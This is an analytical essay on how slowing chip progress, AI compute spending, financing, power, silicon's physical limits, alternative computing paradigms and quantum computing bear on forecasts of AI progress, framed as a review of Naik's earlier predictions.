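Slower progress in chips would probably also change how much companies spend. Suppose the amount of computing they buy is proportional to price^(−*e*), where *e* measures how strongly they respond to price. After five years of slow progress, computing would cost six times as much as on trend. If *e* is 1, total spending doesn't depend on the price, and training compute is 6 times lower than on trend, as in the table. If *e* is 2, companies cut their budgets, and training compute is 36 times lower. If *e* is 0.5, they spend more to compensate, and it is only 2.5 times lower.

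Some evidence suggests *e* is above 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use of AI is growing faster than computing gets cheaper, so total spending keeps rising. But models also became much more useful during those years, so people would have bought more computing even at a constant price.

### Naik's expectations about demand

Naik thought consumers were close to having enough computing power. He was mostly right about their devices, since people keep PCs longer than they used to. He didn't foresee that AI assistants would lead consumers to use far more computing than their own devices can supply. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold. The estimate is informal, but rising rents for old H100s also suggest that demand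 is outgrowing supply.

Naik expected new demand to come from companies that analyse large amounts of data, and many of the buyers are such companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of that capacity. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. Some of the rest ran recommender systems, which use people's past behaviour to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that these systems used about half of Meta's AI computing, which is close to the kind of demand he expected.

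He missed the companies that sell the model itself, which are also the fastest-growing buyers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold a fifth of the total and keep growing a third faster than it does, they will have about 80 percent within five years.

The market for AI chips is quite different from the mass market of ever cheaper devices in Naik's earlier post. AI developers pay more per chip with each generation, and a handful of them now order as much as millions of PC buyers once did.

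Naik also expected companies to add machines if chips stopped improving, which would make computing more capital-intensive. Companies have added machines on a huge scale even though AI chips were still improving quickly, so a boom in data centres does not show that the slowdown scenario has arrived. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Meta expects one of its sites to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the current record.

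### Better algorithms

Naik expected more pressure to improve algorithms too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of a given quality by a factor of about three a year. They measured how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell for open-weight models, then divided by the fall in hardware prices. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition keeps their prices close to costs.

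Price declines vary widely around the average. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving the best scores fell 31-fold a year across all models, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Yet running a whole benchmark on new models costs as much as it used to, or more, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

Training algorithms have improved at a similar pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the improvement at about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, this makes training about 18 times as effective each year. Chips account for only 14 percent of that improvement, and spending and algorithms account for 43 percent each. Spending and algorithmic progress are connected, though, because researchers need a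 lot of computing to test new algorithms.

### Hardware in forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on how fast training compute grows, and therefore on hardware prices. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI that would transform the economy, then asked when a developer could afford it. She assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar buys four times as many operations after five years, compared with 7.3 times as many at the pace since 2023.

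Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI time horizons, which are easier to measure. The research organisation METR measures how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then tests which of those tasks AI agents can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which use an amount of computing *E*:

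*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The constant *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and *λ* is the return on extra experiments. If *E* grows exponentially, algorithms soon improve at a steady *λ*/*β* times its growth rate. *A* and *C* then both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of the developer's total computing, and so does the time horizon if *F* is a power law. If the exponential growth rate of computing halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

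They checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The fit is good but rests on only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

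The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes that chips continue their past trend, so the whole delay comes from slower growth in spending.

The same rule gives the delay if only progress in chips slows. If price-performance grows by 4 percent a year instead of 49, total computing grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, or 78 percent as fast in logarithmic terms. The time horizon then doubles every nine months instead of seven. If the slowdown began at the end of 2025, a one-month time horizon would arrive in about 2030, roughly a year later than without it. The delay would be longer for OpenAI, whose computing for research and training grew 3.3-fold a year, about the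 same rate as the time horizon. Better chips accounted for a larger share of that growth, so the same slowdown would delay OpenAI by about 1.7 years.

A severe hardware slowdown would delay this model's date by one to two years, compared with four years for the slowdown in spending. It would delay a milestone two years away by seven to ten months. The effect would be smaller still if AI systems learn to do algorithms research without much extra computing. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that progress in algorithms depends on computing and not on the number of researchers, human or AI.

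### What could stop spending from growing

Fast-growing revenue can pay for bigger training runs. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew more than fivefold in the first months of 2026, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion in May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Its spending on computing grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

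OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's hopes. These figures come from Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That is more than its revenue for the year, since annualised revenue in February was only about half the November figure.

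Another tripling would bring the bill to $150 billion in 2027. If revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would have to find at least $100 billion elsewhere, and it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. Two months is a short time to judge by, especially after a quarter in which sales rose 50 percent. Insiders blame a disappointing new model, but OpenAI can't afford many of those if its costs triple every year.

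The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also running short of cash. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23 percent. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's trends put that point in early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but both spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. So did Amazon and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

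These companies therefore depend more and more on investors. Together with Microsoft, they plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026. On 30 October, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly in response to this spending. When a company's share price falls, it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may become more cautious.

Until then, money had been easy to raise. By June, the four cloud companies and Oracle had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In August, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Its example was Anthropic, whose suppliers and partners had arranged nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres. In the largest deal, a company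 set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The largest group of lenders with this protection accepted 5.75 percent interest, while those without it, who are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5 percent. But Broadcom earns much of its money from the AI boom, so if AI spending collapsed, lenders would need the guarantee when Broadcom was least able to honour it.

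Some AI developers can still raise money despite the October sell-off. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Investors seem to have become more selective, which could slow one developer's training runs without much affecting another's.

Electricity is a slower constraint. A 2025 study by Epoch AI, summarised by Human Progress, found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continues, the largest will need 9 gigawatts in 2030. The largest data centres of 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for construction and equipment, a site that size would cost about $340 billion.

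Power needs have grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the power needed for a given amount of training compute has roughly halved each year, because chips have become more efficient, calculations use numbers with fewer bits, and longer runs need fewer chips at once. Developers are close to the limits of using fewer bits and lengthening runs. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster, they will soon have to more than double their power use each year to keep training compute growing on trend.

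A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, and few sites already have permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic's partners are building at five sites, owned by several developers, so that work can go on at all of them at once. The data centres opening in 2028 therefore mostly depend on decisions made in 2026. If the fall in AI shares leads companies to cut back, growth in training compute may not slow for a year or two.

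Even with willing investors, spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for many more years. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. If chips improve 49 percent a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for that total to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7.2 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6 percent of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

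If spending on training instead grew 70 percent a year, like the cloud companies' capital spending, and price-performance kept improving 1.49-fold a year, training compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown at this rate since 2024. Gains in price-performance would then account for 43 percent of the growth in training compute instead of 24 percent, so a slowdown in those gains to 4 percent a year would cause a longer delay. Developers would reach the trend's five-year level about three years late, compared with 1.4 years late if spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year.

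## How far silicon can go, and the alternatives other than quantum

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so computing would still cost money even if the chips were free. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compare the two costs for Nvidia's H100. (CMOS is the standard way of building silicon circuits, from two complementary types of transistor.) The chip sold for $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In general:

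cost per operation = chip price / operations in its lifetime + energy per operation × electricity price

If H100s were free, the cost of electricity would remain, and computing would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further gain would have to come from cheaper electricity or from chips that use less energy per operation. By Bernstein's estimates, electricity is already about 14 percent of the yearly cost of a data centre full of Rubin chips, so free hardware would make computing there only 7 times cheaper.

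### Koomey's law

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years. Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016) puts the total gain between the mid-1940s and 2000 at a factor of more than ten billion. Progress then slowed as Dennard scaling failed. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000, and the same figure for graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic.

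Supercomputers did slightly better. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* that their best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the record rose from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per second per watt in the ten years to 2023, doubling every 2.6 years, though the latest rankings it covers show little improvement. Laptops and phones differ because they are idle most of the time. Koomey (2016) found in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016.

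For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time for energy efficiency of about two years. Nvidia's recent chips have improved more slowly than that on 16-bit numbers. The H100 of 2022 does 1.4 trillion operations per joule and the B300 of 2025 does about 2.0 trillion, a gain of 45 percent in three years, or a doubling every 5.6 years. The gain on 4-bit numbers is much larger, but only because the H100 has no hardware for them.

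### Landauer's limit

An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. When the output is 0, three different inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that losing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (3 zeptojoules). IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule Nanomagnetic Switch Supports Fundamental Limit of Computing* describes a 2012 experiment in which Eric Lutz and colleagues reached the limit with a laser trap.

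Switching a gate in an ordinary silicon chip takes at least 100 attojoules (10⁻¹⁶ joules), about 35,000 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, and concludes that chips could in principle become about three million times more efficient.

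### The room left in silicon

Silicon will stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's limit. A transistor that held a bit with only 3 zeptojoules would flip at random from its own heat, and reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times as much. Each operation also switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues add up the two costs:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

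*Q* is the heat from one transistor switching, and *N* is the number of transistors that switch. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* is the average length of wire per transistor, and *V* is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range. For example, they based the range for *N* on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and allowed for up to 100 times as many to cover control circuits. They then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the result.

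The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Ho's team assumes that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so the estimate falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the gain could plausibly be from 41 to 1,040 times.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a more pessimistic estimate, that conventional silicon can improve only about tenfold before reaching its limit. The table converts these gains into dates using Epoch AI's rate, the slower rate since 2000, and the rate implied by Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic over the last three years.

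| Estimate | Gain left | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years | Doubling every 5.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 10 times | 2030 | 2032 | 2042 |
| Ho, low | 41 times | 2033 | 2037 | 2052 |
| Ho, central | 207 times | 2038 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Ho, high | 1,040 times | 2043 | 2049 | 2078 |

Sandia's slides argue for reversible chips, a rival technology, so their author had a reason to stress how close the limit is. But Ho's central estimate is probably too high for chips that anyone would want to buy. The middle of its voltage range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.25 volts. Lowering the voltage to that level from today's 0.7 volts would cut the energy used in wires eightfold, but transistors would switch much more slowly, so a customer would need more chips for the same work. In an industry roadmap that Ho's team cites, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts by 2037. Ho's model also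 leaves out the long wires to memory.

Converting between number formats has the opposite effect. The B300 does 12.7 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, and Ho's ceiling is 370 times higher. Converting through 16-bit numbers instead reduces that factor to about 140. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar problem, since it puts the floor for silicon at around 100 femtojoules per operation without giving a number format. The B300 is already below that floor on 4-bit numbers, at 79 femtojoules, but needs almost five times the floor on 16-bit numbers.

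Taken at face value, Ho's central estimate implies a floor for the price of computing. If chips were free and 207 times as energy-efficient, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100 in 2023. Price-performance would reach that limit around 2042 if it kept doubling every 1.7 years. Energy alone therefore does not rule out fast doubling through 2041, but chips would have to cost almost nothing by then.

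### What the industry plans

The most detailed public plan is imec's. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains the May 2026 version, which runs to 2041.

The first change, the gate-all-around transistor, is already in production. A transistor's gate controls the current through a channel, and in older designs it covers three sides of the channel. In the new design, the channel is a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one, which reduces leakage. imec expects this design to last until about 2030.

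After that, manufacturers plan to stack transistors. Logic circuits use two types, n and p, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. According to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, this fits 1.6 to 1.8 times as many transistors into the same area.

Chipmakers are moving power delivery to the back of the chip. Current normally reaches the transistors from the front, through 15 or more layers of wiring. It loses some energy on the way, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use. Delivering power from the back reduces the loss and frees that space, and imec considers it a requirement for CFETs.

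Printing finer patterns takes better lithography machines. Current extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML can print features down to 13 nanometres. The next type, High-NA, collects light over a wider angle and can print features down to 8 nanometres. Intel accepted the first one for commercial use in December 2025. Samsung plans to use High-NA machines for its smallest nodes from 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

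Shilov lists imec's target dimensions. Multiplying the minimum distance between gates by the height of a standard cell gives a rough measure of the area a piece of logic occupies. The last column compares the resulting density with the density in 2026.

| Node | Year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 times |
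| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 times |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 times |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 times |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 times |

Density would therefore double about every seven years, which is between Naik's slowdown and fast-doubling scenarios. At the old pace of Moore's law, it would rise 64-fold by 2038.

Even this schedule is probably optimistic. 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports that in November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, predicted commercial CFETs in 2036, three years later than imec's mid-year estimate. IBM has shown a stacked design that it hopes to manufacture within five years, and TSMC has built a test circuit of about a thousand CFETs, but no company has announced a date for mass production. The last node on the roadmap, A2, has also slipped, from 2036 in an earlier version, according to Bits&Chips,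 to 2041 in the current one.

A2 may replace the silicon channel with a layer of material a few atoms thick, which would let gates get closer together without much leakage. In June 2026, Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* described working examples on full-size wafers. These show that factories could make such transistors, but the gates are 50 nanometres apart, not yet any closer than in ordinary chips.

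Engineers can also stack whole circuits. imec wants to split a chip into layers, with logic on the newest node and memory and power circuits on cheaper ones. Huawei already sells a phone chip with folded logic circuits, and 凤凰网 says the folding raised its transistor density by 53.5 percent. Stacking shortens the wires but makes heat harder to remove, because more transistors share the same surface.

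New process nodes reduce power less than they reduce area. imec's design kit for A14 offers an 18 percent smaller area than N2 but only 7 percent less power, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio with first A14 logic and eDRAM memory*. TSMC has promised that its own A14, due about three years after N2, will use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Even at that rate, efficiency would double only about every six years. The rest of Epoch AI's 40 percent annual efficiency gain has to come from chip design and lower-precision number formats.

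### Density without cheaper transistors

Denser chips won't make transistors cheaper if wafer prices rise as fast as density. The price of a wafer on the newest node rose about tenfold between 2014 and 2026. If wafer prices rose tenfold again by 2038, each transistor would cost three times as much as now. If they rose 10 percent a year, the pace Mack found before 2015, a transistor would cost about the same as now.

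Transistors look likely to cost more at A16, TSMC's node after N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumour of a 50 percent price increase. TSMC has promised up to 10 percent more density, so each transistor would cost at least 36 percent more. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models the manufacturing cost of a large AI chip and finds that the cost of a billion transistors roughly doubles, from about $5.40 at 5 nanometres to about $11 at A16. Its 5-nanometre figure is higher than the $2.30 calculated earlier, probably because the model allows for defects.

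Stacking doesn't obviously lower the cost per transistor. Shrinking produced more transistors from the same manufacturing steps, while each added layer needs steps of its own. Stacked flash memory still got cheaper because manufacturers can etch one hole through all the layers at once. CFETs built together on one wafer might share some steps in the same way, but the saving will be much smaller if manufacturers make the two halves on separate wafers and bond them. imec's plan to keep memory on older nodes is more promising for costs, since it addresses Or-Bach's complaint that customers pay for the newest process even on parts that don't shrink.

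### AI in chip design

Chip companies already use AI in design, and the published gains are modest. In 2022 Nvidia reported that a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, had designed an adder that was as fast as a standard tool's and 25 percent smaller. GPUs of the H100's generation contain nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Google uses a system called AlphaChip to arrange the blocks on its TPUs. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip's layouts for the TPU v6e had 6.2 percent less wiring than human engineers' layouts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce an earlier version and found that older software often did as well. Google replied that they had not first trained the system on other chips.

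An improvement to one part of a system tends to improve the whole by less. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up one routine in the training of Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These results also come from systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can infer little from them about what AI could do for hardware now.

Forethought describes a possible feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which run better AI. If AI can supply research effort cheaply, it could offset the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, and perhaps speed up progress.

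Factories and experiments take time. imec describes chip development as a multi-year process of design, validation and production. In a comment on the explanation of imec's roadmap, a former employee wrote that engineers vary a process's settings, measure the resulting structures and look for the best combination. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory, so an engineer who needs a finished wafer before trying the next idea gets about four attempts a year.

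Going from working transistors to mass production can take a long time. Shilov (2026) reports in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the Japanese start-up Rapidus has working gate-all-around transistors but is having trouble turning them into memory cells, which may delay mass production beyond 2027.

Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a new node takes three years, half of it thinking and simulation and half of it physical work. If AI makes the thinking and simulation ten times as fast, the node takes about 20 months. Even infinitely fast AI would only bring that down to 18. AI could save some physical work by choosing better experiments, but someone still has to build the machines and run the wafers.

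Designing a new chip on an existing process takes much less physical work, so AI will probably speed up design before it speeds up manufacturing. Chips would also reach the limits of silicon sooner. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, they would reach Ho's 207-fold improvement in 8 years instead of 16.

### Analogue and optical arithmetic

Besides quantum computers, Naik's list of new paradigms had optical, spin-based, DNA and other molecular computing. Analogue and reversible chips also belong on it.

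Analogue in-memory chips save energy by not moving data. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules by Ho's figures, some 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it. An analogue chip instead stores each parameter of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, which is a multiplication. Currents on a shared wire add up, so a grid of cells does a whole column of a matrix calculation at once:

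*I* = *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙ*V*ₙ

IBM demonstrated this in 2023 on speech recognition, with 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. That was far more efficient than Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B300 has since reached about the same figure on 4-bit numbers, though that is a peak speed and IBM's was sustained. Analogue circuits are also noisy, and converting their results back to digital form uses energy. Capacity is a larger obstacle, because IBM needed five chips to hold 45 million parameters, and at that rate a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 11,000 chips. The technology is better suited to small models. Mythic has offered analogue chips for devices such as cameras since 2021, though it ran out of money in 2022 and had to find new investors.

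Optical processors encode numbers in the strength of light beams. Adjustable components multiply the numbers by dimming the beams and add them by combining the beams. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter ran standard neural networks on an optical processor that did 65.5 trillion operations a second on roughly 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, less than the H100 does with 16-bit numbers, because lasers and conversion circuits use much of the power. A few optical processors are on sale, and the German company Q.ANT delivered one to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in 2025.

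Light is better at carrying data than at arithmetic. Sending a bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, and the energy needed rises with distance, while light in a fibre loses very little. Data centres already buy optical links by the million, and imec expects them inside the processor package by about 2030. Optical links improve ordinary computers without anyone having to rewrite software, so they don't amount to Naik's new-paradigm scenario.

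### Spin, DNA and other molecules

Spin-based devices store a bit in the direction of a magnet, which comes from the spin of its electrons. The bit stays without power, and flipping it can take very little energy. Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* reports that Jeffrey Bokor's team at Berkeley erased bits in tiny magnetic dots for about 6 zeptojoules each. That is twice Landauer's limit, though the difference is within the experiment's margin of error. The figure includes only the heat released in the dots, and producing the external magnetic field that flipped them took far more energy.

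Magnetic memory has been on sale for years, and foundries can build it into ordinary chips. It is useful where data must survive a power cut, but it costs much more per bit than DRAM. Processors that compute with spin exist only in laboratories. Magnets take nanoseconds to flip, while a transistor switches in about a tenth of a nanosecond.

In DNA computing, an input strand attaches to a partly paired strand and pushes that strand's partner loose. The freed strand then sets off the next reaction. Chains of these reactions can act as logic gates. In 2011, Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree of Caltech used 130 strands to find the square roots of numbers up to 15, which took hours. In 2025, Kevin Cherry and Qian built a DNA neural network that learned from examples to classify patterns of 100 bits. The reactions are far too slow to compete with a chip, but they can respond directly to molecules in a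 sample or perhaps a cell, whereas a chip needs a sensor.

No company sells a general-purpose DNA computer. DNA storage is a little further along, because DNA stores data very densely and lasts for centuries. In 2023 the French company Biomemory began selling one kilobyte of DNA storage for about $1,000. Other molecular computers would use single molecules as switches. Researchers have made individual switches work, but nobody knows how to wire up billions of them reliably.

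### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, so in principle it can use less energy than the limit. To save energy in practice, the chip must also change its voltages gradually and recover the energy stored in the charge instead of losing it as heat. The energy lost per operation is then roughly proportional to speed, so a gate that runs half as fast wastes about half as much energy per operation.

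That trade is a bad one at current prices. An H100 costs $30,000 to buy and $3,000 in electricity. If a reversible chip had the same purchase price but ran ten times slower, doing the same work would require ten chips. They would cost $300,000 and cut the electricity bill to $300. Reversible chips make sense only if hardware becomes very cheap or power very scarce.

They are also harder to program. ACM Ubiquity's *The 50-year Inflection Point* notes that even an ordinary instruction such as C = A + B erases the old value of C, so compilers would have to keep track of leftover bits and reuse their energy. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy used by its circuits, but the company has no processor on sale.

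### Hanson's steps

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Slowing Computer Gains*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that each big change in hardware makes computers harder to use well. Even if the hardware keeps improving at a steady pace, its economic value grows more slowly after each change. The first such change was parallel computing, which required programmers to split up work that used to run on one fast core. Three-dimensional chips would be the second, because programs would also have to keep data close to the processor that needs it.

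Hanson expected the third step, reversible computing, to begin between about 2030 and 2035. From then on, engineers would have to use part of each improvement to run gates more slowly. With *n* gates running at speed *f*, the work done is proportional to *n* × *f*, and the power to *n* × *f*². If the power is fixed, *f* must fall as 1/√*n*, so the work grows only as √*n*, and four times as many gates do twice the work. At imec's planned pace, density doubles every seven years, so the work done would double every 14 years, which is well inside the slowdown scenario.

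The record supports the first step. Flamm's figures show that growth in single-task speed slowed much more after 2005 than growth in throughput, so people whose programs could not run in parallel lost the most. Hanson's date for the third step assumed that chips would reach Landauer's limit by about 2035, but even at 40 percent a year, silicon gates would not get there until the 2050s. The practical energy limit for ordinary silicon is much higher, and most of the estimates above have chips reaching it in the 2030s or 2040s, so Hanson may be roughly right about the timing for a different reason.

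He doubted that all the steps together would slow progress by more than a factor of four over 50 years. Starting from Moore's two-year doubling, that means a doubling every eight years at worst, which is still faster than Naik's slowdown scenario. For simulating brains, which already work in parallel and keep memory close to processing, he expected progress to slow by a factor of two at most.

Neural networks have the same advantage. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, so a few specialists can adapt the basic routines to a new chip and everyone else's models will run on it. Hanson's argument therefore applies much better to other software, which has no single operation that a new kind of chip could take over.

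## Quantum computing

The quantum computer is the only alternative to silicon on Naik's list that has already led governments and companies to replace software, although nobody has yet built one large enough to threaten them. A large quantum computer could finish a few kinds of calculation that ordinary computers never will. For nearly everything else, it would be slower and far more expensive than a cheap laptop.

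### Qubits and interference

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a mixture of both, called a superposition, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes:

state = *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩

Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and it destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes and *n* qubits have 2^*n*, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵. But measuring *n* qubits gives only *n* bits, so a quantum computer can't just try every answer at once and report the right one.

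A quantum computer can make wrong answers cancel because amplitudes can be negative. One common gate turns a 0 into a combination of 0 and 1 with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a 1 into a combination with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying the gate twice to a 0 gives the outcome 1 an amplitude of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the outcome 0 an amplitude of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the qubit is certain to be 0 again, whereas a coin tossed twice is still random. This cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes is called interference.

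Interference helps only if the problem has a structure that makes wrong answers cancel, as factoring does. To see how 15 can be factored, consider the remainders when successive powers of 2 are divided by 15. They are 2, 4, 8, 1, then 2 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but in 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find its length by interference.

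The other big speed-up is in simulating molecules and materials, which are themselves quantum systems. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) explains that for many such problems, the memory an ordinary computer needs grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Most problems have no known structure of this kind. For a blind search through *N* possibilities, Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm takes about √*N* steps instead of *N*, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better.

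### Does each added qubit become exponentially harder?

Naik took from Kurzweil the question of whether quantum computers become exponentially harder to build as qubits are added. If they do, engineers gain nothing, even though each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes.

Without error correction, Kurzweil's worry is justified. If each gate fails with probability *p*, a program of *G* gates runs without an error with probability:

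(1 − *p*)^*G* ≈ e^(−*pG*)

With one error per 1,000 gates, a 1,000-gate program succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-gate program succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking a standard encryption key takes hundreds of millions of gates.

Ordinary computers correct errors by keeping copies, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit destroys the state it holds. Engineers instead spread one logical qubit over many physical ones and measure only whether neighbouring qubits match. In the simplest version, three qubits represent the same value, and if one differs from the other two, the computer flips it back. This fails only when at least two qubits flip. If each qubit flips with probability *p*, the chance of failure is about 3*p*², or 0.03 percent when *p* is 1 percent.

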